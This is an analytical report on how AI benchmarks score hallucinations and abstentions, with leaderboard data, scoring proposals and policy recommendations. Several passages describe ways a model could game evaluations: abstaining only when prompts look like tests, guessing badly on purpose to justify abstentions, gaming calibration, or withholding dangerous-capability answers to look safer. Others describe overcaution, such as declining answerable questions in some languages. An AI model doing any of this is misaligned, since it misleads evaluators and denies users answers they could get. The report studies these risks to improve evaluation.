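More cautious models usually answer fewer questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon fits this pattern. Its accuracy on version 1 was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while its hallucination rate fell from about 49% to 15%. Artificial Analysis attributes its rise in the index to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score on version 1, at 42 and 43. Out of 100 questions, Argon got 50 right and 8 wrong, while Astra got 63 right and 19 wrong. If each error deducted three points instead of one, Argon would score about 27 and Astra about 6. Their scores would be equal at a penalty of roughly 1.1 points, so someone who thinks a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than a right answer does good should prefer Argon.

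Google then partly reversed this change with Gemini 4 Carbon. Its accuracy on version 1.1 was 10 points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. At the current weights, the extra accuracy added 1 point to the index score and the extra hallucinations subtracted 0.35, for a gain of 0.65. The net score also rose, from 46 to 54.

The trade-off was less favourable for Grok 4.3, whose accuracy and hallucination rate both rose by 8 points over its predecessor's. These changes would have cancelled out under the equal weights of January 2026, but would raise a model's index score by 0.4 under the October weights.

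Models can also improve on both measures at once. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. On net, about four of those became correct answers and the other 15 became abstentions or partly correct answers. OpenAI's cheaper Sol line improved on both measures over two releases. GPT-6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 60%, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its accuracy was about five points lower. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it a week later. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), accuracy rose by eight points and the hallucination rate fell to 54%.

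Caution may have made these gains smaller. A developer that adds knowledge and caution in the same release can report higher accuracy than before, but the new model might have scored higher still if it always guessed.

### A low rate without knowledge

In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on the version 1 leaderboard, at 1% according to Artificial Analysis. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have had a rate of 0%.

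In January 2026, such a program would have earned 6.25 of the 12.5 points available on this part of the index. Based on their version 1 results, Gemini 3 Pro would have earned 4.1, GPT-5.5 4.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 5.3. The program would have failed nearly everything else in the index, so it could not have ranked highly. But all three models could have gained points by abstaining more only on AA-Omniscience.

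The later weights reduce this problem. The same program would now score 5 of 15 points, compared with 8.3 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 10.2 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Readers still need a model's accuracy to interpret its hallucination rate.

### Signs that developers reacted

Developers' publications contain little evidence that the benchmark changed how they trained their models. The most relevant case is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which reported a hallucination rate from an internal test. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copy gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to the original values.

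OpenAI told Fortune that it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card, the technical document published with the model, gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate counts errors among all responses or only among questions the model failed, or whether abstaining improves it.

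The announcement shows that OpenAI thought a lower hallucination rate would appeal to customers, but not that AA-Omniscience was the reason, since the company used its own test. The rate was not a headline metric either; the opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights results in mathematics, cybersecurity and ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models explore unfamiliar environments.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had section headings on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on factual reliability. The higher hallucination rate had little effect on the new model's ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra and took second place. At the current weights, a nine-point rise in the hallucination rate lowers the index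 score by only 0.45 points, and a 4.5-point gain in accuracy would offset it.

### Other explanations for the changes

Developers were working on honesty before AA-Omniscience existed. OpenAI researchers had published their argument against accuracy scoring two months earlier, and GPT-5-mini already abstained on most SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's low hallucination rates at the benchmark's launch cannot have been a response to it either. Customer complaints about invented facts may have prompted both the developers' work and Artificial Analysis's benchmark.

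Growth in model size is another possible cause, but it explains accuracy better than abstention. In the launch results, larger models were generally more accurate but not consistently more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, among the lowest then recorded, and beat larger models in the Kimi K2 family on net score. Growth in size could therefore account for much of the rise in correct answers since 2025, but it would not explain the sudden falls at Google and OpenAI.

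Reasoning effort seems to matter little at the higher settings. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the two settings above it. Claude Fable 5.1 got 66% right at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. Comparing one model at "xhigh" with another at "max" is therefore unlikely to create a 40-point gap, though lower settings could behave differently. Artificial Analysis ran the Claude Fable models with a fallback to another model, so some of the answers may have come from that other model.

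Revising the test affected some models much more than others. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), net scores fell by an average of two points. But Argon's hallucination rate dropped from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may explain part of Argon's drop, since even a careful model loses marks when the answer key is wrong. Correcting them should also have lowered Astra's rate by more than a point, however, so this explanation is incomplete. Comparing Argon's new rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro's old one would greatly overstate Google's progress.

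Developers could also have tuned their models to the test by using its published questions to teach the models when to abstain. Jackson and colleagues had released 600 of the original questions to help developers build more reliable models. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed those questions from the main test and released a new public set. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

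That agreement is weak evidence against tuning. Artificial Analysis had calibrated the public set to give results consistent with the private one, and the comparison dates from the month the public set was released. Private questions also protect only against memorised answers. A model could learn to abstain when given short, difficult factual questions with an instruction to admit ignorance, and so do well on both sets while still bluffing in ordinary conversation.

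### Agreement with other tests

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA without saying how errors would be scored. Their results can be converted into hallucination rates, which provide a partial check on the starting point.

| Model | Rate on SimpleQA | Rate on AA-Omniscience, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ~97% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | ~92% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | ~86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ~48% | 58% |

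Gemini 3 Pro ranked highest and Claude Opus 4.5 lowest on both tests, so the differences between developers in late 2025 were not limited to AA-Omniscience. Grok 4's results differed widely between the two tests, which suggests that how often it guessed depended heavily on the questions or the instructions. Only AA-Omniscience included an instruction that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Running SimpleQA again on the Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models, without that instruction, would show whether their greater caution extends beyond the test used to rank them.

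GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on both OpenAI's internal test and AA-Omniscience. In every version of the announcement that Forlini describes, Astra's rate on the internal test was less than half of Sol's. Astra's rates on the two tests are very different, at 4.2% on OpenAI's and 51% on AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience uses deliberately difficult questions and leaves correct answers out of its denominator, which could produce a gap of that size even if the model behaved the same way on both tests.

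GPT-5.5 looks better on the medical questions in MetaMedQA than on AA-Omniscience. It recognised more than half of the faulty questions in MetaMedQA, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was about 86%. The two tests measure different skills. A model can find a fault in a question by reading it closely, but a question about an obscure tax rule may be clear, and the model has to recognise that it never learned the answer.

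## Scoring designs that would make honest abstention pay

Benchmark makers can reward abstention in several ways. These differ mainly in what information about the scoring a model receives and how easily a developer could game them.

### A fixed, hidden penalty

The smallest change is to keep a benchmark's questions and deduct points for wrong answers, without telling the models about the penalty. If the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are already public, anyone can rescore the benchmark without running it again. Ravikumar used such counts to rescore SimpleQA with penalties of one and two points. The table gives scores per 100 questions, with ranks in brackets.

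| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
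| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| A program that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth under either penalty. With a penalty of two points, the two models that attempted only a quarter of the questions rank first and second. But a program that never answers would outscore all eight models under both penalties.

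A model scores higher than it would by abstaining on every question only if the share of its attempted answers that are right is above the confidence threshold. The highest share among the eight models is o1-preview's 47%, just short of the 50% needed when a wrong answer loses one point. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard for models. If a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points instead, four of the eight models would score above zero.

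A ranking does not help anyone choose a model if a program that never answers comes first. Ravikumar wants leaderboards to publish abstention rates and scores under several penalties for wrong answers, so that readers can see how serious errors must be before each model is no longer worth consulting.

Although the penalty is hidden from the models, developers can read the rule. Their easiest response is to make a model more cautious about everything until its abstention rate is close to the one that scores best. The model would then give fewer false answers, but it would be as cautious about answering a pub quiz question as about stating the weight limit of a lift.

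### Asking for the answer anyway

A model can also cut its errors by abstaining so often that it withholds correct answers too. To detect this, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked each model for its best guess whenever it abstained. They then calculated the share of its potential errors it had withheld and the share of its potential correct answers it had given. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1 for perfectly chosen abstentions and about 0 for random ones.

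They tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. When prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions and scored 0.006. GPT-5-mini answered 29% under the same instruction and scored 0.345. It answered 56% and scored 0.444 with a longer prompt that included a request for a confidence figure, the points for each outcome and some principles of honest speech.

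With the short instruction, 22% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, compared with 36% with the longer prompt. But with the short instruction it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

A model could game the second stage by deliberately guessing badly, which would make its abstentions look justified. Publishing accuracy with those guesses included would give developers a reason not to train models to do this.

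### Stating the penalty in the question

Under an open rubric, test-takers know how errors and abstentions affect their score. Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In three versions of the test, they added a line to each question, offering 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points. In a fourth version, they instructed the models never to abstain and to make their best guess.

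The researchers tested whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt their consistency check, which makes a model abstain if its two answers disagree. With a closed rubric, which leaves the scoring unstated, the check had lowered all four models' accuracy. The table shows the results when the question stated the rubric.

| Model | No penalty, without → with check | Penalty of 1, without → with check |
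|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check now raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still too willing to answer.

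The small gains with no penalty come from a different procedure. A check that abstains is useless to a model that must always answer, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who knows the rubric can adapt a safeguard to it, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy. The check also takes three responses instead of one, and the researchers did not adjust for the extra computation.

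An open rubric can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the question included an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, almost as high as o4-mini's, because it was following that instruction.

### Models in permanent exam mode

Kalai and colleagues compare models with students, and in their 2025 paper they describe models as always in "test-taking" mode. Students know when they are taking an exam and how wrong answers affect their marks, so they can guess there and be more careful elsewhere. The paediatricians who declined to guess about an invented fracture may have made the same distinction. A model usually gets a benchmark question in the same form as a question from a user, without being told how answers are marked. If training and selection reward guessing on such questions, the model has little basis for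 guessing only on tests.

An open rubric supplies the missing information, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to normal use. A model might follow every stated rubric and still give a confident guess when a user asks for the dose of a medicine. Closed-rubric questions with penalties suited to each subject could test whether a model can identify, without being told, when a mistake would be serious, though the examiner would have to put a number on each kind of harm.

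A model that sees a rubric can also infer that it is probably taking a test. A developer could train a model to be careful only when the prompt mentions scoring, and leave its ordinary conversation unchanged. Evaluators could catch this by asking similar questions with and without a rubric and publishing both results.

### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model might respond to the mention of abstention but ignore the confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters, using the same rubric as Kalai and colleagues. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

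Changing the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more. One version declined 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one.

Results for larger models are mixed. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), 11 leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time on school maths, medical and science questions with stated penalties of 1 to 100 for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that penalties of up to 100 barely changed how often models abstained, even on Humanity's Last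 Exam, where most of their answers were wrong.

The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that it would earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 1 for an error and earn 0.4 for abstaining. About 42% of the answers it gave were wrong, and raising the penalty to 100 hardly changed this. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%.

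GPT-5-mini did not maximise its score in either case. With the penalty of 100, it should have answered only when more than 99% sure, and with the reward of 40, it should never have answered. Wording also cannot be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results from a small test that stated penalties instead of rewards, and the models Moon tested ignored the threshold even though the rubric included a reward.

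Moon therefore wants evaluations with open rubrics to report how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and whether its decisions change with the threshold. Otherwise a developer could produce a high abstention rate by adding one line to the prompt and present it as good judgement.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues used a simple rule to accept or withhold each model's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, based on the model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models in their main table, but none rose above zero, the score for never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well.

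Moon used questions with known answers to convert small models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than instructing the models to reply "I abstain". But when Moon built the conversion from one set of questions and used it on a harder set, the models did worse at a 75% threshold than if they had never answered. Benchmarks would need to state whether they are testing a model alone or with software like this.

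### Results across a range of penalties

A single penalty suits only one level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per puzzle when errors lost no points, but −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 in that stricter test. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering entirely.

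Publishing results at several penalties would let a hospital and a quiz website each use the results for the penalty that suits it. With a closed rubric, this takes only one run of the test, because the examiner can mark the same answers at every penalty. With an open rubric, the models must take the test again at each penalty, which costs more but shows whether they adjust. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for one penalty each.

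Leaderboards usually want one number for each model, and averaging across penalties brings back the problem of a single threshold. If a model behaves the same way at every penalty, its average score over penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 equals its score with a single penalty of 3.25, which implies a threshold of 76%. If the examiner instead uses the equivalent rewards for abstaining (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9), the average reward is about 0.54, so the threshold is only 54%.

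The choice of scale can change the ranking. On the SimpleQA figures above, Claude 3 Sonnet beats o1-preview when the examiner averages over the penalties, scoring −57 against −114, but loses when the examiner averages over the rewards, scoring 46.0 against 47.6. The two versions rank the models the same way at any one threshold, but the penalty version gives more weight to the strictest thresholds because its losses have no limit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scale that avoids very large losses. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. A leaderboard that averages over thresholds should state which scale it uses and choose it before seeing the results.

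### A test of products on sale

Researchers can also use penalties to compare finished products. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial services that search a customer's documents and answer from them. They loaded each service with the same 1,000 documents, one for each question, and asked all 1,000 questions three times. An error lost four points, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%, but the services received no information about the penalty.

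For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions and counted any answer as an error, even a correct one, because it must have come from the model's memory instead of the documents.

| Service | Correct | Abstained | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
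| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The Gemini service had the highest accuracy, but ranked second to OpenAI's at penalties of 1 and 4 and last at a penalty of 9. All three services were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, but they differed much more in how often they answered.

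The researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they have published their data. Their own product did not win. Only the prompts for the OpenAI and Gemini services included instructions to decline if the documents did not help. There are few special questions, but the gap between 98% and 17% or 22% is too large to be luck.

The special marking rule affected the ranking, however. Of the Gemini service's 53 answers to questions the documents did not cover, 33 were factually correct. If those had counted as correct, the Gemini service would have scored about 0.70 at a penalty of 9 and stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai's service. A company that needs answers from its own contracts may prefer the strict rule, while someone looking up a public fact may not care where the answer came from.

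The penalty also gives honest but unhelpful abstentions the same zero as abstentions on questions that nobody could answer. For example, CustomGPT.ai's service declined 289 times when the documents contained the answer, usually because its search had found nothing.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Another design includes questions with no answer and gives models a full point for saying so. This needs no penalty for wrong answers, so a benchmark could keep accuracy as its main metric. Ravikumar thinks benchmark makers can do this today with questions that no model could answer, but considers it an open problem for facts that only some models have learned.

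A few such questions do little to discourage guessing if a model can't recognise them. Suppose one question in ten has no answer and the model can't tell which. Saying "I don't know" then earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing earns more if the guess has at least a 12% chance of being right when there is an answer. A third of the questions would have to be unanswerable to raise that threshold to 50%.

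Developers could also train models to spot typical signs of a faulty question, such as a missing number, without making them better at recognising gaps in their knowledge. Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one that differs in one detail would make this harder, and would identify models that decline anything unusual.

### Confidence scores beside accuracy

A benchmark can also require a probability with each answer. Ravikumar wants leaderboards to include a calibration measure beside accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. Because the result depends on how the examiner groups the answers, Ravikumar also wants leaderboards to include the grouping method. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use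 groups.

Calibration error is easy to game. A model that gets half of its answers right has no calibration error if it reports 50% confidence every time. Abstaining can also make a model look better calibrated, because if it answers only when it is confident, the calculation leaves out the questions it was unsure about. Ravikumar therefore treats calibration figures as strictly comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions.

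*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, records each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This creates a different loophole. A refusal has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. A model that is 50% sure of its answer and honestly says so can expect 0.25, so it would do better to refuse, as it would at any confidence between 25% and 75%. Publishing accuracy alongside the Brier score would expose a model that did this, since it would answer few questions correctly.

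*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) deducts points from models whose confidence barely varies, such as those that claim nearly 100% on every question. This penalizes unjustified confidence, but the score is no longer a proper scoring rule, because a model that really was 97% sure of every answer could gain by reporting less confidence in some of them.

### Faulty keys, languages and safety refusals

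Penalties for wrong answers make mistakes in the answer key do more damage to scores. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. Suppose each of these errors made the right answer count as wrong. With a one-point penalty, a model that knew all of virology would score 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14 per question, while a program that never answered would score zero. Over the whole test, a perfect model would fall below zero only if the penalty were above about 14 points. Benchmark makers should therefore check their answer keys before adding penalties. Researchers have already rechecked 5,700 of the MMLU questions for a version called MMLU-Redux.

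Models may also abstain more in some languages than in others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that rightly declines medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the knowledge. It would be unfair, however, for the model to decline Swahili questions it could answer as well as it answers English ones. An overall abstention rate can't distinguish between the two cases.

Ravikumar suggests comparing questions of equal difficulty and reporting, for each language, both the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers given. If a model declines 40% of the Swahili questions and 10% of the English ones, but its Swahili answers are more often correct, it is probably being too cautious in Swahili. Human exams have a similar problem with cautious candidates, but here it is the users who lose out.

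A rule that gives zero for any response that doesn't answer the question would treat safety refusals as admissions of uncertainty, so Ravikumar would score them separately, on safety benchmarks. Graders would then need a separate category for safety refusals, and some responses would be hard to classify, because a model can say "I'm not able to help with that" either for safety reasons or because it is unsure. Asking for a best guess, as Zong and colleagues do, might help tell the two apart, since a model that declined because it was unsure can still guess.

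### Long answers and requests for help

All of these designs work best when a question has one short answer. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstained deliberately simple, and would like benchmarks to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess". A long report may contain 40 sound claims and one invented date, and an honest version would omit or flag only the date. Ravikumar does not extend the penalty rule to long documents or tasks with many steps, and considers this an open problem.

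In such tasks, a model in doubt often does best to pass the question on. Mohamadi and colleagues ordered five of their puzzle-solving models from most to least cautious. Each puzzle went to the first model, and whenever a model abstained, the next one tried. The group solved 88% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. A benchmark that scored the whole group would reward a cautious model for handing over the right puzzles, whereas scoring each model alone on accuracy would count every handover as a failure.

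If an agent can ask the user for help, the scoring rule needs to deduct points for asking. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room, but the instructions don't say in which of two offices. It is 60% sure that the user means the main office. A correct booking earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so booking straight away is worth 0.2 points on average. If the rule deducts 0.1 points for asking, and asking makes the agent 95% likely to book correctly, then asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. The agent should therefore ask unless it is more than 90% sure.

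The deduction for asking a question discourages an agent from checking every detail, much as a supervisor's impatience might discourage a trainee from calling about each routine prescription. The benchmark also needs a simulated user who can reply. The designers would have to limit what that user can reveal, because an agent could try to get the whole solution from the user and lose only a tenth of a point.

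## What leaderboards, labs and standards bodies would have to change together

A benchmark maker could adopt any of these designs alone, but developers would still compete on many other benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. A developer could make its models more cautious, but they would rank lower on those benchmarks. Benchmark makers and developers each have a reason to wait for the others, so moving to scoring that rewards admitting uncertainty is a coordination problem.

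### Why acting alone loses

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check that makes a model abstain if its two answers disagree. The check lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. Suppose their developers, OpenAI and xAI, care only about which model ranks higher, and each must decide whether to add the check. The table gives GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 in percentage points.

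| Who adds the safeguard | GPT-5's lead on accuracy | GPT-5's lead on net score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI only | −7 | 26 |
| xAI only | 13 | −16 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |

When models are scored on accuracy, OpenAI does better without the safeguard whatever xAI does. If xAI leaves it out, OpenAI ties without it and trails by seven points with it. If xAI uses it, OpenAI leads by 13 points without it and by six with it. The same is true for xAI, so both companies leave the safeguard out, and their models give about three times as many wrong answers as they would with it. When models are scored on net score, each company does better with the safeguard whatever the other does, so neither needs the other to promise to use it.

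Changing one benchmark alone has too little influence. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten benchmarks equally, all with the same trade-off as SimpleQA, and one of them switches from accuracy to net score. The safeguard would raise GPT-5's score by 23 points on that benchmark and lower it by 7 on each of the other nine, so its average would still fall by 4 points. OpenAI would get the highest average by having the model abstain on the reformed benchmark and guess on the rest.

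The benchmark's makers also take a risk. Their new scores can't be compared with the old ones, and developers can leave the test out of their announcements or quote a different number from it, as often happens with SimpleQA.

### How much weight net score would need

Suppose a headline metric gives a weight of w to net score and the remaining 1 − w to accuracy. If the safeguard lowers accuracy by a and raises net score by n, it raises the headline metric when w × n is greater than (1 − w) × a, which is to say when

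w > a/(a + n).

With a closed rubric, the safeguard lowers GPT-5's accuracy by 0.07, from 0.49 to 0.42, and raises its net score by 0.23, from 0.05 to 0.28. A weighted average of the two therefore rises only if the weight on net score is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.23), or about 23%.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Net score gained | Weight needed on net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 23% |
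| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.09 | 53% |

These weights are approximate because Kalai and colleagues round their scores to two decimal places. The true weight could be from 47% to 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 20% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.5.

This headline metric equals accuracy minus w times the share of wrong answers. A weight of 53% on net score means a penalty of 0.53 points per error, which sets a confidence threshold of about 34%. The weight at which a safeguard starts to raise a model's score depends on how many correct answers it withholds for each error it prevents. Per 100 questions, the safeguard withholds 7 correct answers and prevents 30 wrong ones for GPT-5, compared with 10 and 19 for Gemini 3 Pro. A more precise safeguard would raise the score at a lower weight.

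On the imaginary leaderboard of ten equal benchmarks, w is also the share of benchmarks that would have to switch to net score. That means three benchmarks for GPT-5, five for Grok 4 and six for Gemini 3 Pro. Real benchmarks differ in their trade-offs, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, all three shares are far above the 5% of the Artificial Analysis index that clearly rewards abstention.

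### What each organisation controls

| Organisation | What it controls | A useful first change |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Questions, marking and the official metric | Count correct answers, errors and abstentions separately |
| Index publishers | Which tests count, and how much | Give a penalised score enough weight to affect rankings |
| AI developers | Launch tables and system cards | Publish all three counts wherever they quote accuracy |
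| Human-preference arenas | What voters see and choose between | Check facts and report errors beside the votes |
| Conferences | What authors must report | Ask for error and abstention rates in papers about benchmarks |
| Makers of evaluation software | Default marking and record-keeping | Make three outcomes the default |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Rules for its shared tests | Maintain an agreed set of penalties |
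| NIST, the US standards agency | Voluntary guidance and its own tests | Define abstention and explain how to report it |
| The EU AI Office | Oversight of the EU's code of practice for AI models | Ask developers to state how their tests treat abstentions |
| Large buyers | Tender requirements and private tests | State their own error penalty and ask for results under it |

Ravikumar counts four efforts within a year to account for abstention in benchmarks, including the FACTS leaderboard, which reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge. But Ravikumar also points out that neither HELM, which reported calibration, nor AbstentionBench, which measured abstention directly, changed what the main leaderboards reward.

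Outsiders can publish tests too. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions on five criteria. One criterion, transparency, included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank models precisely, but the test covers the longer answers that SimpleQA leaves out.

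The index publisher Artificial Analysis already counts errors, but AA-Briefcase, one of the largest components of its index at 15%, may not catch convincing fake citations. The AI judges that apply its checklist are given a model's finished documents but not the sources cited in them, and are told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed. Extending the hallucination rule from the firm's legal benchmark to AA-Briefcase would reduce the reward for bluffing in long documents.

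Arenas have a related problem, because visitors vote for whichever of two responses they prefer and may not check the facts. An arena could keep the vote as a measure of preference, have experts check a sample of the responses, and publish each model's error rate next to its rank.

Changing evaluation software may be the quickest way to reach many benchmarks at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends two programs, Inspect and Moonshot, that come with many public benchmarks already installed. If the makers of these programs sorted answers into three outcomes by default, evaluators would get a count for each outcome without benchmark authors having to rewrite anything. Benchmark authors could still choose a different headline metric, so the new default would provide the counts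 without changing the incentive.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST's AI centre (then called CAISI, and CAISSI by October) published a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended for anyone who evaluates AI systems. NIST hopes that better tests will also inform purchasing. A recommendation in the guide could therefore influence many organisations but would not compel any of them.

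Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft does not cover asking systems how confident they are. The Princeton researchers call this essential for judging whether an agent can monitor itself, and recommend measuring calibration and using proper scoring rules. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only slightly.

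They also found that errors in answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. If an agent confidently solves a task and the key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from a customer service benchmark, almost every agent's ability to predict its own failures appeared to improve.

The international network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The guide's glossary defines refusals as cases where a model declines because of safeguards and has no entry for abstention, so evaluators who follow it have no ready category for a model that declines because it doesn't know. The guide also leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, which might have covered abstention.

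The guide concentrates on what models can do, and there is good reason to measure that separately from how they handle uncertainty. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. If a model got credit on this test for saying "I don't know", a developer could make it look safer by training it to withhold answers it could give. Tests of dangerous abilities should therefore require a best guess and report accuracy. NIST could recommend accuracy for measuring ability and a penalised score for measuring how a model handles uncertainty.

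NIST can also set an example in its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's programme keeps its test data hidden from models and will begin with models that process both images and text. NIST could publish three outcomes for each model in this programme without waiting for anyone else to agree.

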